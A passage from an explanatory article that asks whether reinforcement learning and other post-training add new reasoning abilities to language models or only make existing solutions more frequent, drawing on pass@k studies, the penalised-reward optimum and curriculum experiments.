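| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 0.02 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Average pass@256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but their base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

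Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also report that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that comparison covered only two problems.

Their result for distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, was different. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation is ordinary instruction tuning with long solutions as the responses, so instruction tuning can add more than format, depending on the data.

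Whether the base model could already solve a problem depends on how reliably it has to solve it. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, but someone who can't check the answers won't know which one to believe. Knowing a fact, as defined earlier, requires a prompt that recovers it reliably, and by the same standard this base model can't solve the problem.

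### Why reinforcement learning tends to reweight

There is a mathematical reason to expect reinforcement learning to favour what a model already does. Many methods penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show the best possible result under such a penalty:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

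Here $p_0$ is the starting model's probability for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct solution has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, while a common wrong one has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the correct solution's weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which makes it 44 times as likely as the wrong one. A response that starts with zero probability would stay at zero.

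The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues left it out of their own training runs and the base model still scored higher at large $k$. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a simpler obstacle. A common method samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If one of eight attempts succeeds, training makes that attempt more likely and the other seven less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of one in 1,000, all eight fail more than 99% of the time.

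Cai and colleagues confirmed that ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed pass@256, which fell by 0.5 percentage points on average across five starting models. They then gave the models a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the models' ability, applied more reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. Pass@256 was then 9.8 points higher than it had been for the starting models.

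This result is evidence against the hypothesis, since a few dozen worked problems helped to extend what the models could solve. But the gain doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone, and most of the five models had already had some post-training. A rise in pass@256 also doesn't prove that an ability is new. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%, even though the starting model could already solve it occasionally.

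### When reinforcement learning adds something

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the disagreement has no single answer because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. If it can carry out the steps but never combines them, reinforcement learning can teach it something new. If it can't carry out the steps either, it probably needs other training first.

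In the middle case, post-training added an ability but built it from parts the model already had. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to combine the functions by computing $f(g(x))$, which the earlier training had left out, and they could apply this skill in new settings.

In Qu's own experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never happened to produce a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps fixed this, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

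Two more studies suggest that the starting point matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining and found that models with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. The training left performance on six benchmarks outside mathematics essentially unchanged, while instruction tuning lowered it by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that much longer training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles. The larger gain is hard to dismiss as a change of format. But that model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and higher average scores can't show whether it sometimes solved such puzzles before the training.

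### Which version survives

A fairly strong version of the hypothesis holds for conversational norms. Base models can already answer a question, keep to a register and refuse a request, and small changes make them do so by default. Li and Liu therefore classify many forms of instruction following, format control and style as elicitation, meaning that training makes behaviour within the model's practical reach more likely. They say the base model already produces such behaviour stably. This overstates the reliability of models that can reply to a bare question but usually continue the text instead.

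The claim that post-training adds only format is too narrow, because instruction tuning can also set a model's stance on immigration and make it worse at recalling the areas of lakes. It also fits replying and stopping better than asking a clarifying question at the right moment, which tuned models still did badly after far more training than LIMA had.

For reasoning, only a weaker version of the claim holds: pretraining supplies most of the steps and, for many problems, an occasional complete solution. Post-training can make those solutions reliable, combine steps in new ways, and add methods from a stronger model. How much it adds in the largest systems is uncertain, because Yue and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more reinforcement learning would let a model solve problems its base model cannot.
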